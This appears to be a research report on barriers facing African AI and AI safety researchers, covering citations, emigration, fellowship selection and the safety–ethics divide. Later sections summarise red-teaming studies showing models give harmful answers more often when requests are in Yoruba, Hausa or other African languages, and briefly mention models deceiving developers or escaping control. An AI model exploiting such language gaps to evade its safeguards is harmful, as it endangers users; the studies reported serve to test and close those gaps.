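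The table uses data from other countries as a rough check on whether doctoral training is linked to citations. It compares the share of each country's leading AI authors and inventors who have a PhD, as reported by Stanford HAI, with the share of the country's AI articles from 2019 to 2024 that are top-cited, calculated from ETO's Research Almanac.

| Country | Leading AI authors and inventors with a PhD, 2025 | AI articles that are top-cited |
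|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 51.1% | 18.2% |
| South Korea | 42.5% | 14.5% |
| United States | 42.0% | 16.4% |
| France | 40.7% | at most 12.9% |
| Canada | 36.6% | 16.1% |
| Japan | 35.7% | at most 9.1% |
| Italy | 33.9% | 13.1% |
| Germany | 25.8% | 12.8% |
| India | 18.5% | 6.1% |

India is lowest in both columns and the United Kingdom highest, but the relationship is weak. Germany has a much smaller share of PhD holders than Japan but a higher top-cited rate. Nine countries are too few to show that more doctorates would lead to more citations. Stanford HAI's talent data also does not include African countries, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about Africa.

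### Emigration

When a researcher emigrates, their country produces fewer new papers and a university there loses a potential supervisor, so one departure can reduce output for many years.

African data scientists and academics often leave for Europe or North America for better facilities, stable funding and higher pay, according to Agbeyangi and Lukose. The *International AI Safety Report* names the United States as the top destination for AI talent. Neither source gives a figure for how many AI researchers have left Africa.

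Large technology companies have brought few research jobs to Africa. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (Chan, Okolo and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 study of 62 AI laboratories run by Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. About two thirds of the laboratories were outside the United States, but they had only about a third of the staff. Four laboratories were in Africa and none were in South America.

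Emigration is partly a result of the other barriers. Someone who leaves because a university has no GPUs or research grants might have published little had they stayed, so a paper by an African researcher abroad is not necessarily one that Africa has lost. Some emigrants also return or recruit others. The first director of Google's AI laboratory in Accra came from Senegal and had previously worked for Facebook in California.

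India had the largest net outflow of leading AI authors and inventors among the countries in Stanford HAI's 2025 data, at 16.9 people. The figure is a 12-month rolling average, so if it refers to monthly movements, India lost about 200 people over the year, or 0.4% of the roughly 50,000 in the dataset. The loss could still matter if those who left were unusually productive, and emigration in earlier years would have added to it.

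### Conferences, visas and travel

Leading conferences are especially important in machine learning because researchers publish much of their best work there and meet future employers, supervisors and co-authors. A researcher from a poorer country may have to pay for a long flight, a hotel, a registration fee and a visa application, with no guarantee of getting the visa.

Visa refusals have kept some researchers from attending conferences. Canada refused visas to a number of African researchers who planned to attend NeurIPS in Montreal in 2018 and in Vancouver in 2019. These cases do not show how much visa rules reduce Africa's research output.

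The pandemic moved both NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference, online in 2020, so authors did not need visas or flights. This provides a partial test of how much travel barriers matter. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of that year's papers in which no African, Latin American or Southeast Asian country was among the ten largest contributors. Vietnam ranked highest of these countries, at 27th, and no African or Latin American university was among the top 100.

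This suggests that travel is not the main reason so few papers come from these regions. The test is imperfect because researchers submitted their ICML papers before the conference moved online. Removing travel for a year also does not provide the training and equipment needed to produce a paper.

ICLR has since been held in Kigali in 2023 and Rio de Janeiro in 2026, and NeurIPS had a second site in Mexico City in 2025. A nearby conference could raise local attendance immediately, but any effect on authorship would probably take longer because people need time to find collaborators and start new projects.

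Published attendance totals do not show whether this happened. Stanford HAI counts about 11,000 people at ICLR 2025 and 26,000 at NeurIPS 2025, but it combines online and in-person attendance and does not break attendance down by country. Comparing the share of African participants in Kigali with the shares in the years before and after would be a useful test.

There is little sign that holding ICLR in Kigali in 2023 led to a large, lasting change in authorship. Sallan's partial map of ICLR 2025 still showed few authors in Africa or South America. The Kigali meeting may have had a smaller effect, and it may have brought benefits that authorship does not measure, such as helping a student find a supervisor.

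### Why some published papers attract fewer citations

A good paper can attract few citations because few people notice it. Small early differences in citations can also grow, an effect sociologists call cumulative advantage. Researchers often find papers through the reference lists of other papers, and search engines may rank highly cited work first.

In a simple model of this effect, one paper has two citations after its first year and an equally good paper has one. If each new citation is twice as likely to go to the first paper, the expected totals after 30 more citations between them are 22 and 11, so the gap grows from one citation to 11.

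Authors at well-known universities may have an early advantage because they have larger networks and give more talks. Researchers who cannot travel to conferences miss some early chances to meet people and present their work. Cumulative advantage would then turn a small difference in visibility into a large difference in citations.

Detailed evidence about Africa-based scholars comes from political science, so it may not apply to AI. Between 1956 and 2021, 20 leading political science journals published articles about Africa by 903 authors, counting only articles cited at least once. Africa-based scholars made up 13% of these authors but only 4% (two of 45) of the most influential 5%. The measure of influence gives more weight to citations from authors who cite many influential scholars.

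The gap appeared after 2010, when Africa-based scholars made up 17% of the authors and 27% of the most influential group. By 2021, 78% of the authors who were neither African nor based in Africa cited others like themselves more often than chance would predict, up from 64% in 2010. African and Africa-based authors also became more likely to favour authors from outside both groups in their citations.

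Differences in method and resources could explain part of the gap. Leading political science journals increasingly favour experiments and other quantitative methods, which often need money and specialised training, and Africa-based scholars published fewer such studies. These figures therefore do not prove that authors ignored African work because of where it came from.

AI research has a similar but weak link between resources and citations. Chen and colleagues examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. Among papers that reported their GPUs in enough detail, those with ten times the computing capability ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations, after adjusting for factors such as topic and year. Hardware explained very little of the variation in citations. The best-equipped fifth of papers had more than 80% of the computing capability but only 27%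 to 32% of the citations.

That is a correlation, and well-equipped groups often have other advantages, such as famous members. The study also covers only papers accepted by leading conferences. Lack of hardware could therefore be a serious barrier to producing a paper even if it has little effect on how often accepted papers are cited.

Some African papers on AI in health are well cited, so an African affiliation does not always mean few citations. Most of these papers came from international partnerships, which may improve the research, bring it to a wider audience, or favour projects that were already promising.

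### How well do these explanations fit India?

India's researchers evidently have enough money, equipment and training to produce many papers, so something other than volume must explain why only 6.1% of those papers are top-cited.

Hardware is unlikely to be the main reason. In Chen and colleagues' study, 14.5% of the best-equipped papers were among the most-cited 10% for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the others. At that rate, even if every Indian paper belonged to the less well-equipped group, about 9% should still be among the most-cited 10%. The comparison is rough because leading conferences select papers much more strictly than many of the journals and conferences in the Almanac.

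Training fits the data better. India has the smallest share of PhD holders in the table above, and a weaker research environment could produce many competent papers but few influential ones. Emigration could have a similar effect if the researchers most likely to write highly cited papers are also the most likely to leave. It is also consistent with the data, but neither factor has been shown to cause India's low rate.

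About 13% of Chinese AI articles are top-cited, and a general bias against research from outside the West would not explain why China does so much better. China's researchers may benefit from having so many colleagues at home to cite them, but India also has a large research community. Some Indian universities may reward staff for the number of papers they publish, which would raise output without raising citations. Testing that would require comparing universities with different promotion rules.

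India's experience suggests that cheaper computing and more grants could greatly increase the number of African AI papers without a similar increase in top-cited ones. African health research has the opposite pattern, with few papers but many citations. To increase both in African AI research, new funding would probably have to support experienced supervisors and research partnerships as well as equipment.

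## What further barriers are specific to AI safety research?

Many people enter AI safety research through a fellowship, a mentor or a personal contact, and many of the organisations that provide these are in the San Francisco Bay Area or southern England. This probably makes it harder for researchers in Africa to enter the field, even if they have enough money and computing power. The size of this effect is unknown because the main training programmes don't publish figures on where their applicants and fellows come from.

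### How the field grew

Oxford and Berkeley were two of the field's earliest centres. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran an institute at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an independent institute that later settled in Berkeley. Both warned that an AI system far more capable than people could escape human control. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, took up the problem and brought it donors and recruits.

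In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these worries into questions that machine learning researchers could test, such as how to stop a system from finding loopholes in its goal. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, all in the Bay Area. London became another centre, home to Google DeepMind and later the government's AI Security Institute.

Much AI safety research is still shared outside the usual academic channels. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety, and that new work often appears as preprints and blog posts. For AI ethics, they collected the complete proceedings of two conferences, but for safety they had to add papers from 35 well-known laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection. A student who doesn't know those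 names has no starting point as obvious as the ethics conferences. However, preprints and blogs are free to read, and anyone can post on a forum without paying for a flight or a conference fee.

People in the field often hold several positions. Ryan Kidd is co-executive director of MATS, a leading training programme for safety researchers. He also co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI, recommends grants through the funding site Manifund, and advises several other groups, including Black in AI Safety and Ethics. Someone with this many roles can introduce a newcomer to a mentor, an employer and a funder. A researcher without such a contact has to find each one separately.

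### Who is behind the conference papers?

The language-model classification published in July 2026 also shows how much AI safety research has links to the field's main organisations. It covered all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, of which 2,328 (4.2%) were safety papers.

| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
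| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The definition is narrower than ETO's because it puts ethics and fairness in a separate category, and truthfulness, reliability and explainability in another. The largest safety topics are interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457), robustness to attacks (298) and red-teaming (286), in which people try to make a model misbehave. Only 26 papers are about policy and governance.

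The makers then searched the text of about 2,300 safety papers for mentions of safety organisations, training programmes and funders on a list. About 600 papers had a confirmed link to at least one. They also assigned each of these papers a primary organisation, the one that seemed to have led the work. MATS came first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The method credited Mila more generously than it credited companies, so their order means little. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

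Philanthropic funding is much more concentrated. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, in 120 papers. They thanked the next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Researchers who rely on donations therefore have few alternatives if Open Philanthropy rejects their application. But 120 papers are about 5% of the safety papers, so most authors probably had other support, such as a university salary, a government grant or a company job. Acknowledgements also don't show how large a grant was.

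Most of the recent growth has come from outside this network. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did (16%). The totals imply a share of about a third across 2019 to 2025. The makers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 share by only a percentage point or two.

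These organisations therefore do not control who publishes safety research at the leading conferences, but they may have much more control over full-time safety jobs and over work that rarely appears at conferences.

The classification has no country data. The 804 papers from 2026 without an identified link could come mostly from large American and Chinese universities, which would leave African researchers no better off. The dataset includes the web address of each paper's page on the conferences' review website, where authors usually list an institution, so somebody could add countries to the existing data.

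### Getting into a fellowship

MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, and many of the mentors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offers $5,000 a month for living costs and $8,000 a month for computing over ten weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. For a researcher in Lagos or Accra, a place would remove most of the usual shortages. It can also lead to a career, since about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*.

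AI safety fellowships are hard to get into wherever applicants live. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*, an analysis of its summer 2026 applications, reports 126 offers for 2,203 applicants (5.7%). *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* describes acceptance rates below 5% as very common in AI safety.

MATS's scoring favours people who already have experience in the field. For technical applicants, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS then multiplied the research part by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was only related to their chosen projects, and by 0.6 if it was distant from them. An applicant who earned 80 out of 100 on all three parts would keep a total of 80 with direct experience but drop to 64 with distant experience. A programme has good reason to prefer relevant experience, but that experience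 is easier to get in a city with safety research groups.

References show a similar pattern. MATS tells applicants that strong references from known researchers are significant evidence of fit. In the summer 2026 data, references from AI safety organisations had the strongest association with success. Applicants who had one were 12.4% (apparently percentage points) more likely to appear on mentors' ranked lists. Applicants with references from government, policy or other industries tended to have lower chances.

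Applying again also seems to help. Mentors ranked 15.2% of repeat applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, though most of the gap arose in the stages before mentors got involved.

The results show which kinds of experience are associated with success, and an applicant in a country with no safety organisations will find some of them hard to get. They don't prove that contacts get people in, because someone who has worked for a safety organisation may be better at safety research, and weaker candidates may be less likely to apply again.

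Fellows also gain contacts they can use later. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, and 123 replied. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. In an earlier survey, reported in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 82% of alumni said their peers had been the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Fellows work together in MATS offices in Berkeley and London, so some of this benefit would be hard to reproduce online.

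Mentor selection also depends on people already in the field. According to *MATS mentor selection*, advisers rated prospective mentors out of ten, and MATS generally accepted those rated at least seven. It also chose some rated between five and seven to broaden the research, partly because it suspected that its advisers had biases.

Remote programmes are another way to enter the field. *SPAR Spring 2026* advertised more than 130 part-time projects, most taking 5 to 20 hours a week, and did not require research experience. A student in Kampala with reliable internet and enough free time could join one without getting a visa or moving.

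### Where fellows come from

MATS has published more about its applicants than most programmes have, but it has not published their nationality or country of residence. *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives applicants' level of education and shows that completed applications rose from 878 to 2,210 over four cohorts. *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares results by gender. In summer 2026, 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women met the mentors' standard, a difference that could be due to chance. MATS could run the same comparison by country if it has recorded where applicants live.

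Other programmes publish only partial data on where their participants are. Kairos, which supports student AI safety groups, had 65 organisers at 51 universities in only 11 countries in its autumn 2025 round. A 2026 fellowship in Cape Town had ten fellows from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are African, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

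In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a researcher then living in South Africa describes applying to every open fellowship and being rejected several times before getting into MATS. The researcher resigned the following Monday and had six weeks to move out. Someone with children, debts or a passport that makes visas difficult might not have been able to take the place.

Manifund reports that eight of the 24 participants in a November 2024 training camp in South Africa went on to apply for entry-level positions such as fellowships. All eight passed the first screening, and about two reached later stages. This suggests the applicants were credible, but the group is too small to show whether they did better or worse than similar people elsewhere.

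### Access to frontier models and their developers

Anyone with a paid account can send questions to a commercial AI model and study its answers, but interpretability researchers need the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes information. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private. Researchers studying how a model developed an unwanted behavior may also need its training data or earlier versions of the model.

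Outsiders can often use models with public weights instead. Anthropic expects even its own fellows to work mainly with open models and publicly available services, and more than 80% of past fellows produced a paper. Most of the safety papers at the 2026 conferences had no identified link to a leading developer. Researchers can therefore publish safety research without access to a company's private systems, though that access matters for studying how the newest models behave inside the companies that build them.

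Even public access can be expensive. Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing, 15 times the $1,000 that many of the African data scientists who pay for computing could afford, according to Tsado and Lee's analysis.

Contact with a developer's staff may be harder to replace than access to its models. Anthropic's fellows work with its researchers for four months, and the company says more than 40% of earlier fellows received a full-time job offer. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the share at 25% to 50%. Fellows in the 2026 cohorts had to live in the United States, Britain or Canada during the programme and already have permission to work there, because Anthropic did not sponsor their visas.

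This rule excludes most people in Africa. Anthropic sponsors visas for many of its full-time employees, so a Kenyan researcher could still apply for a permanent job, but without the fellowship that helps others get one. By contrast, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, England, has taken people from any country and paid for their visas, travel and lodging.

No published work seems to compare how much access researchers in different countries have to frontier models or to the staff of the companies that develop them. The fellowship rules are clear evidence of a barrier, but they don't show how many African researchers would have joined without it.

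### The division between safety and ethics

Researchers who study harm from AI can also miss the safety field's funding and contacts because their work carries a different label. To measure the division between safety and ethics, Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on either subject at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classified authors by their papers in the same way, then mapped the co-authorship links among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

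They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two researchers in the same field, either safety or ethics. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. Of those involving an ethics researcher, 68.2% were with another ethics researcher. These percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 links joining two safety researchers, 36 joining two ethics researchers and 17 joining one of each. If people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, only about 51 of every 100 links would have been within the same field.

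That arithmetic has no separate category for authors with a mixed record, meaning those who have worked on both subjects, yet they made up 51% of the 4,564 authors. Roytburg and Miller must have left them out or assigned each of them to a side, so the 83.1% does not show how many people have worked on both.

The method itself also creates some of the separation. A co-written safety paper moves all its authors towards the safety label, so co-authors tend to have matching labels. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, but shuffling breaks the link between labels and shared papers, so the check cannot correct for this effect.

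Their other measures show a smaller divide. About 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two sides, compared with 52.9% with shuffled labels. This reliance on a few people therefore mostly reflects the very prolific authors found in almost any research network.

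Safety and ethics papers also rarely engage with each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score more than 3,500 papers on how far they discussed the other field and combined its ideas with their own, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 59 papers made a serious attempt to bring the two fields together, and 32 were openly hostile. Disengagement needn't reflect ill will, since a paper on a new attack against image recognition has little reason to discuss justice.

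The division between AI ethics and AI safety could affect African researchers' careers. Someone in Nairobi who studies discrimination in lending software would probably publish at an ethics conference and find co-authors and referees there. Selectors for a safety fellowship might then see this experience as only distantly relevant and not recognise the referees. A safety funder might consider the project outside its remit. Even if the paper were published at ICML, the 2026 classification would put it under ethics and fairness, although ETO's broader definition of safety might include it.

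Views about which risks matter most may have a similar effect. MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants to rank AI risks and scored how closely each answer matched its reference order. Among applicants in the top fifth on this score, mentors ranked 15.1%, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth, according to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*. If the reference order puts catastrophic risks first, as the programme's focus suggests, an applicant most worried about surveillance or biased software would score low. The score may also reflect how much applicants had read about the field, and most of the gap arose in the earlier stages of selection. MATS found a correlation but has not shown that applicants lost their places because of their priorities.

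Governance researchers are in some respects better placed than ethics researchers. MATS has tracks for policy and technical governance with their own scoring, so it doesn't judge those applicants mainly on programming. But only about 1% of the conference safety papers in the 2026 classification were on policy and governance, either because conferences are less receptive to governance papers or because they receive fewer of them.

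Organisations that work on AI in Africa often describe their work in terms of ethics and rights. The Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* lists the African Observatory on Responsible AI as a flagship project and describes its aim as a future that respects rights, with safety and security as an additional strand. A young researcher in the region may therefore know people who work on responsible AI but nobody who calls their work AI safety. Neither study of the division recorded authors' countries, so nobody has measured whether it affects Africans more than others.

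### Choice or exclusion?

African researchers may also be rare in AI safety because many prefer to work on something else. With one small grant, a computer scientist in Malawi could either build a tool that helps clinics detect tuberculosis or study whether a future model might deceive its developers. The tool has a clear local benefit and the researcher can see whether it works, whereas the safety study may have little chance of changing how a company in California trains its models. Choosing the tool would be a reasonable judgement about where the work will do most good, and a low number of safety papers would then not be a sign of unfairness.

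Other African researchers may be working on the dangers they consider most serious, such as the election manipulation and job losses in Segun and colleagues' agenda, without appearing in the counts.

Researchers' choices also depend on which jobs exist and which fields they have heard of. If several employers in a country pay for health research but none pay for safety research, a decision to work on health is weak evidence of what the researcher would choose if both were paid. Similarly, a student who has never heard of alignment hasn't had the chance to choose or reject it.

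There is clearly some unmet demand. According to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, more than 1,000 people applied for the Cape Town fellowship and about one in 100 got in. But the total does not show how many Africans applied, because applicants came from around the world, including Oxford and Stanford, and the programme was partly intended for researchers who face strict visa rules elsewhere.

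Application records would be the easiest way to learn more. If African applicants received offers less often than others with the same scores, experience and project choices, that would be strong evidence that the selection process excluded them. If they succeeded equally often but few applied, the explanation would lie before selection, in preferences, awareness or eligibility rules. Programmes would have to combine several years of data, because a single year would probably include too few Africans to reveal anything but an extreme difference. For example, if 2% of the applicants to MATS in summer 2026 lived in Africa, that would be 44 people, of whom two or three would have received offers at the average success rate.

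A survey of AI researchers at African universities could reach people who never apply. It would ask whether they are familiar with AI safety, what they would work on if every topic offered the same salary and funding, and what has stopped them from changing topic. Asking the same questions in Europe or North America would show whether African researchers have different priorities or only different opportunities.

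Observing what researchers do when the constraints change would be more convincing than asking them about their preferences. A funder could give African researchers grants to spend on any AI topic, and also offer a randomly chosen half of them a safety mentor and contacts in the field. If few in either group took up safety, preference would be the better explanation. If many more in the mentored group did, a lack of contacts or information would have been holding them back.

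Studying researchers who have already moved abroad would be a rougher test. If African doctoral students in Berkeley or London took up AI safety as often as classmates with similar training, that would suggest their earlier location mattered more than their priorities. But people who emigrate may have unusual interests, so a study would need data on what they worked on, and wanted to work on, before they left.

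## Does it matter where AI safety researchers work?

Location probably matters more for testing AI systems than for inventing alignment methods. People who think it matters argue that safety methods work less well in places researchers do not study, that local researchers notice risks others miss, and that the people AI affects should help decide what counts as safety. Researchers have often measured how safely models behave in African languages, but far less often what local researchers notice. Who should decide what counts as safety is a question about fairness and power, which measurement cannot settle.

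### Safety across languages

Developers mostly use English examples to train models to refuse dangerous requests. This training carries over only partly to low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training or testing AI.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiZulu, with about 1,000 prompts in each language. An AI model wrote realistic scenarios for each country, with two harmless and two harmful requests per scenario. Native speakers checked the prompts and corrected the machine translations from English. A second AI model scored 2,500 answers from each of the ten models on a scale of 0 to 100. The table shows five of these models.

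| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, public weights) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B (adapted to African languages) | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
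| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, public weights) | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap between English and the African languages is 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 44 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Luna was safer in African languages than any of the other nine models were in English, so the choice of model can matter more than the language. The judge was another OpenAI model and may have favoured Luna, although people checked a sample of its judgements.

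A model can get a low safety score without giving dangerous help. Some answers in African languages were too garbled or incomplete to help anyone. A test that only checks whether the user got what they asked for would count these answers as refusals and make weak models look safe. Someone asking a harmless question about a medicine would get no usable answer either.

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers scored whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the request, to distinguish caution from a failure to understand. The highest refusal rate was 69% in English, while at least one model refused nothing in Yoruba. Often the models had not understood the request. Aya 101, a model built to cover 101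 languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests.

GPT-4o Mini had the largest gap, giving harmful answers 23 percentage points more often in Yoruba than in English. Even in English, Aya 101 gave harmful answers to 60% of requests. All six models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in West African languages. The test had only 14 prompts, so a single answer changes the rate by seven percentage points, which makes the size of the gap less reliable than its direction.

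Governments have also tested whether AI models' results change with the language of the test. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes one such exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. A later exercise covered AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. According to UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, the agents were only marginally safer in English, where they passed about 40% of the tests, and in some cases they were less safe in English. The two models' best pass rates in any language were about 57% and 35%, compared with about 99% in an earlier test of conversations. For these agents, poor safety in every language was a bigger problem than the differences between languages.

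The safety gap between low-resource and widely used languages seems to have narrowed for the strongest models. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, including one from 2023 in which GPT-4's safeguards failed 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% of the time in widely used ones. AfriGuard used a different test, so the figures are not directly comparable, but its two-point gap in 2026 suggests that developers can largely solve the problem.

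### Is location the cause?

These results show that safety is weaker in languages that developers have neglected, but not that the neglect comes from where researchers work. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the gap to causes such as too little training text and too few examples of native speakers' preferences. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that inside models, harmful prompts in these languages were only weakly connected to the patterns that English safety training produces. That evidence is correlational. A company in California could also respond to it by hiring more speakers of the languages concerned.

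AfriGuard needed people who spoke African languages, but only some of them needed to live in Africa. Its two lead authors work at Saarland University in Germany, but they and most of their co-authors belong to Masakhane, a network for research on African languages. The team also included researchers at universities in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Senegal and South Africa, and 30 named annotators and translators.

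The same project offers some direct evidence that studying a language improves safety in it. Azime and colleagues further trained a small model, Tiny Aya Earth, on their data. Its score for telling safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8 out of 100. The training worked less well on a second model, where most of the improvement was in English.

Developers may not know which languages need this work. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited about 20 safety datasets that cover Hausa, Swahili or French. It found that the data for individual languages often did not support claims that a dataset covered many languages, and that the problems were mostly worse for languages with fewer resources. A company could test its model on a "multilingual" dataset and learn very little about how safe the model is in Hausa.

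### Do local researchers notice different risks?

Translating an English test into Yoruba doesn't add risks that the test's designers never thought of. Anyanwu and colleagues wrote 228 of their 400 prompts from scratch because existing tests lacked suitable Nigerian scenarios, such as false political claims spreading on WhatsApp. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a model that, when used in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Someone who had never heard of those products would be unlikely to ask a model about them.

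*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) made a more direct comparison by testing leading models with public weights on both translated prompts and versions adapted to local circumstances. The adapted versions revealed failures that the translated ones missed. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) went further by building its tests in ten African languages from questions that local experts wrote.

These studies compare types of prompt and don't compare researchers. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that a test reflects the laws, institutions and language its makers know, and proposes an experiment that could disprove this. An automated tester would work only from an English-centred list of harms, while people from the places concerned tested the same models. If the automated tester found locally specific harms as often as the local evaluators did, the evaluators would add little. Developers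 could also learn about local harms from reports after a product's release, but only once the harm had happened.

### Severe harms that tests elsewhere could miss

Most of the examples so far involve harm to one person or group at a time. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to disasters. It defines critical harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage equal to 5% of a country's annual GDP. The harm must also be sudden, and it must be harm that would not have happened without frontier AI.

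The 5% rule is a response to the way AI developers define economic catastrophe. Ireri and colleagues cite company safety frameworks with thresholds in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and compare what a $200 billion loss would mean for Kenya and the United Kingdom. The table adds São Tomé and Príncipe, the African country with the smallest economy.

| Country | Annual GDP | A $200 billion loss | Loss equal to 5% of GDP |
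|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | about 6% of GDP | $180 billion |
| Kenya | $130 billion | about 1.5 times GDP | $6.5 billion |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | about 243 times GDP | $41 million |

Five percent of Britain's GDP is close to the companies' $200 billion threshold, but a loss equal to Kenya's entire annual GDP would fall below it. However, deaths also count under the companies' frameworks, so a disaster that killed thousands of Kenyans would qualify whatever it cost.

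Ireri and colleagues break a disaster down into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and exposure (the people and systems it can reach). Their example is the World Health Organization's malaria campaign of the 1950s and 1960s, which used much the same strategy everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where the hazard was the same but health systems were weaker and more people were at risk.

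AI systems could run into the same problem. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 needed for universal health coverage. Suppose hundreds of clinics use the same AI assistant, and it mistakes the first cases of an epidemic for a milder disease. In a hospital with a laboratory and several doctors, somebody would probably notice. In clinics with one nurse and no power for laboratory tests, the assistant could repeat the mistake until the disease had spread widely. Researchers testing the assistant in the hospital would find the same error but consider it minor.

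AI could also harm people who never use it. Ireri and colleagues describe how AI-written incitement to violence could spread by radio, text message or word of mouth to people without internet access, in places with few fact-checkers. A safety plan that relies on a person to stop an AI agent could fail when the internet connection drops. Testing only a model's answers would miss both dangers.

This argument is conceptual. The electricity and staffing figures show that health systems are fragile, but nobody has shown that AI is likely to cause a disaster of this size in them. Ireri and colleagues suggest splitting the work of assessing that risk. AI specialists, who could work anywhere, would estimate what a model can do. African health, security and conflict experts would then estimate what would happen if somebody used it in Africa, so location would matter only for the second estimate.

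### Who decides what counts as safety?

The claim that affected people should have a say doesn't depend on whether they would find more risks. A country that must live with a technology's consequences has an interest in the rules for it, even if foreign experts understand the technology better.

Segun and colleagues make this case for Africa. They accept that the risks of frontier models are universal, but expect the damage to be uneven. If powerful countries concentrate on technical dangers, they argue, international rules may neglect social and economic ones. Someone testing whether a model can deceive its developers would have no reason to study how AI might affect customer service work, for example. Outsourced services such as call centres contribute about $200 million to Ghana's economy, and AI could make it cheaper for foreign companies to do that work at home.

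Segun and colleagues also found that African countries are poorly prepared to take part. They found evidence of governmental or non-governmental activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 countries they examined. Their proposals include an African AI safety institute and tests in more than 25 African languages.

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how institutions use a system and whether people can challenge the results. Orembo's examples include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of loans and automated welfare decisions with no right of appeal.

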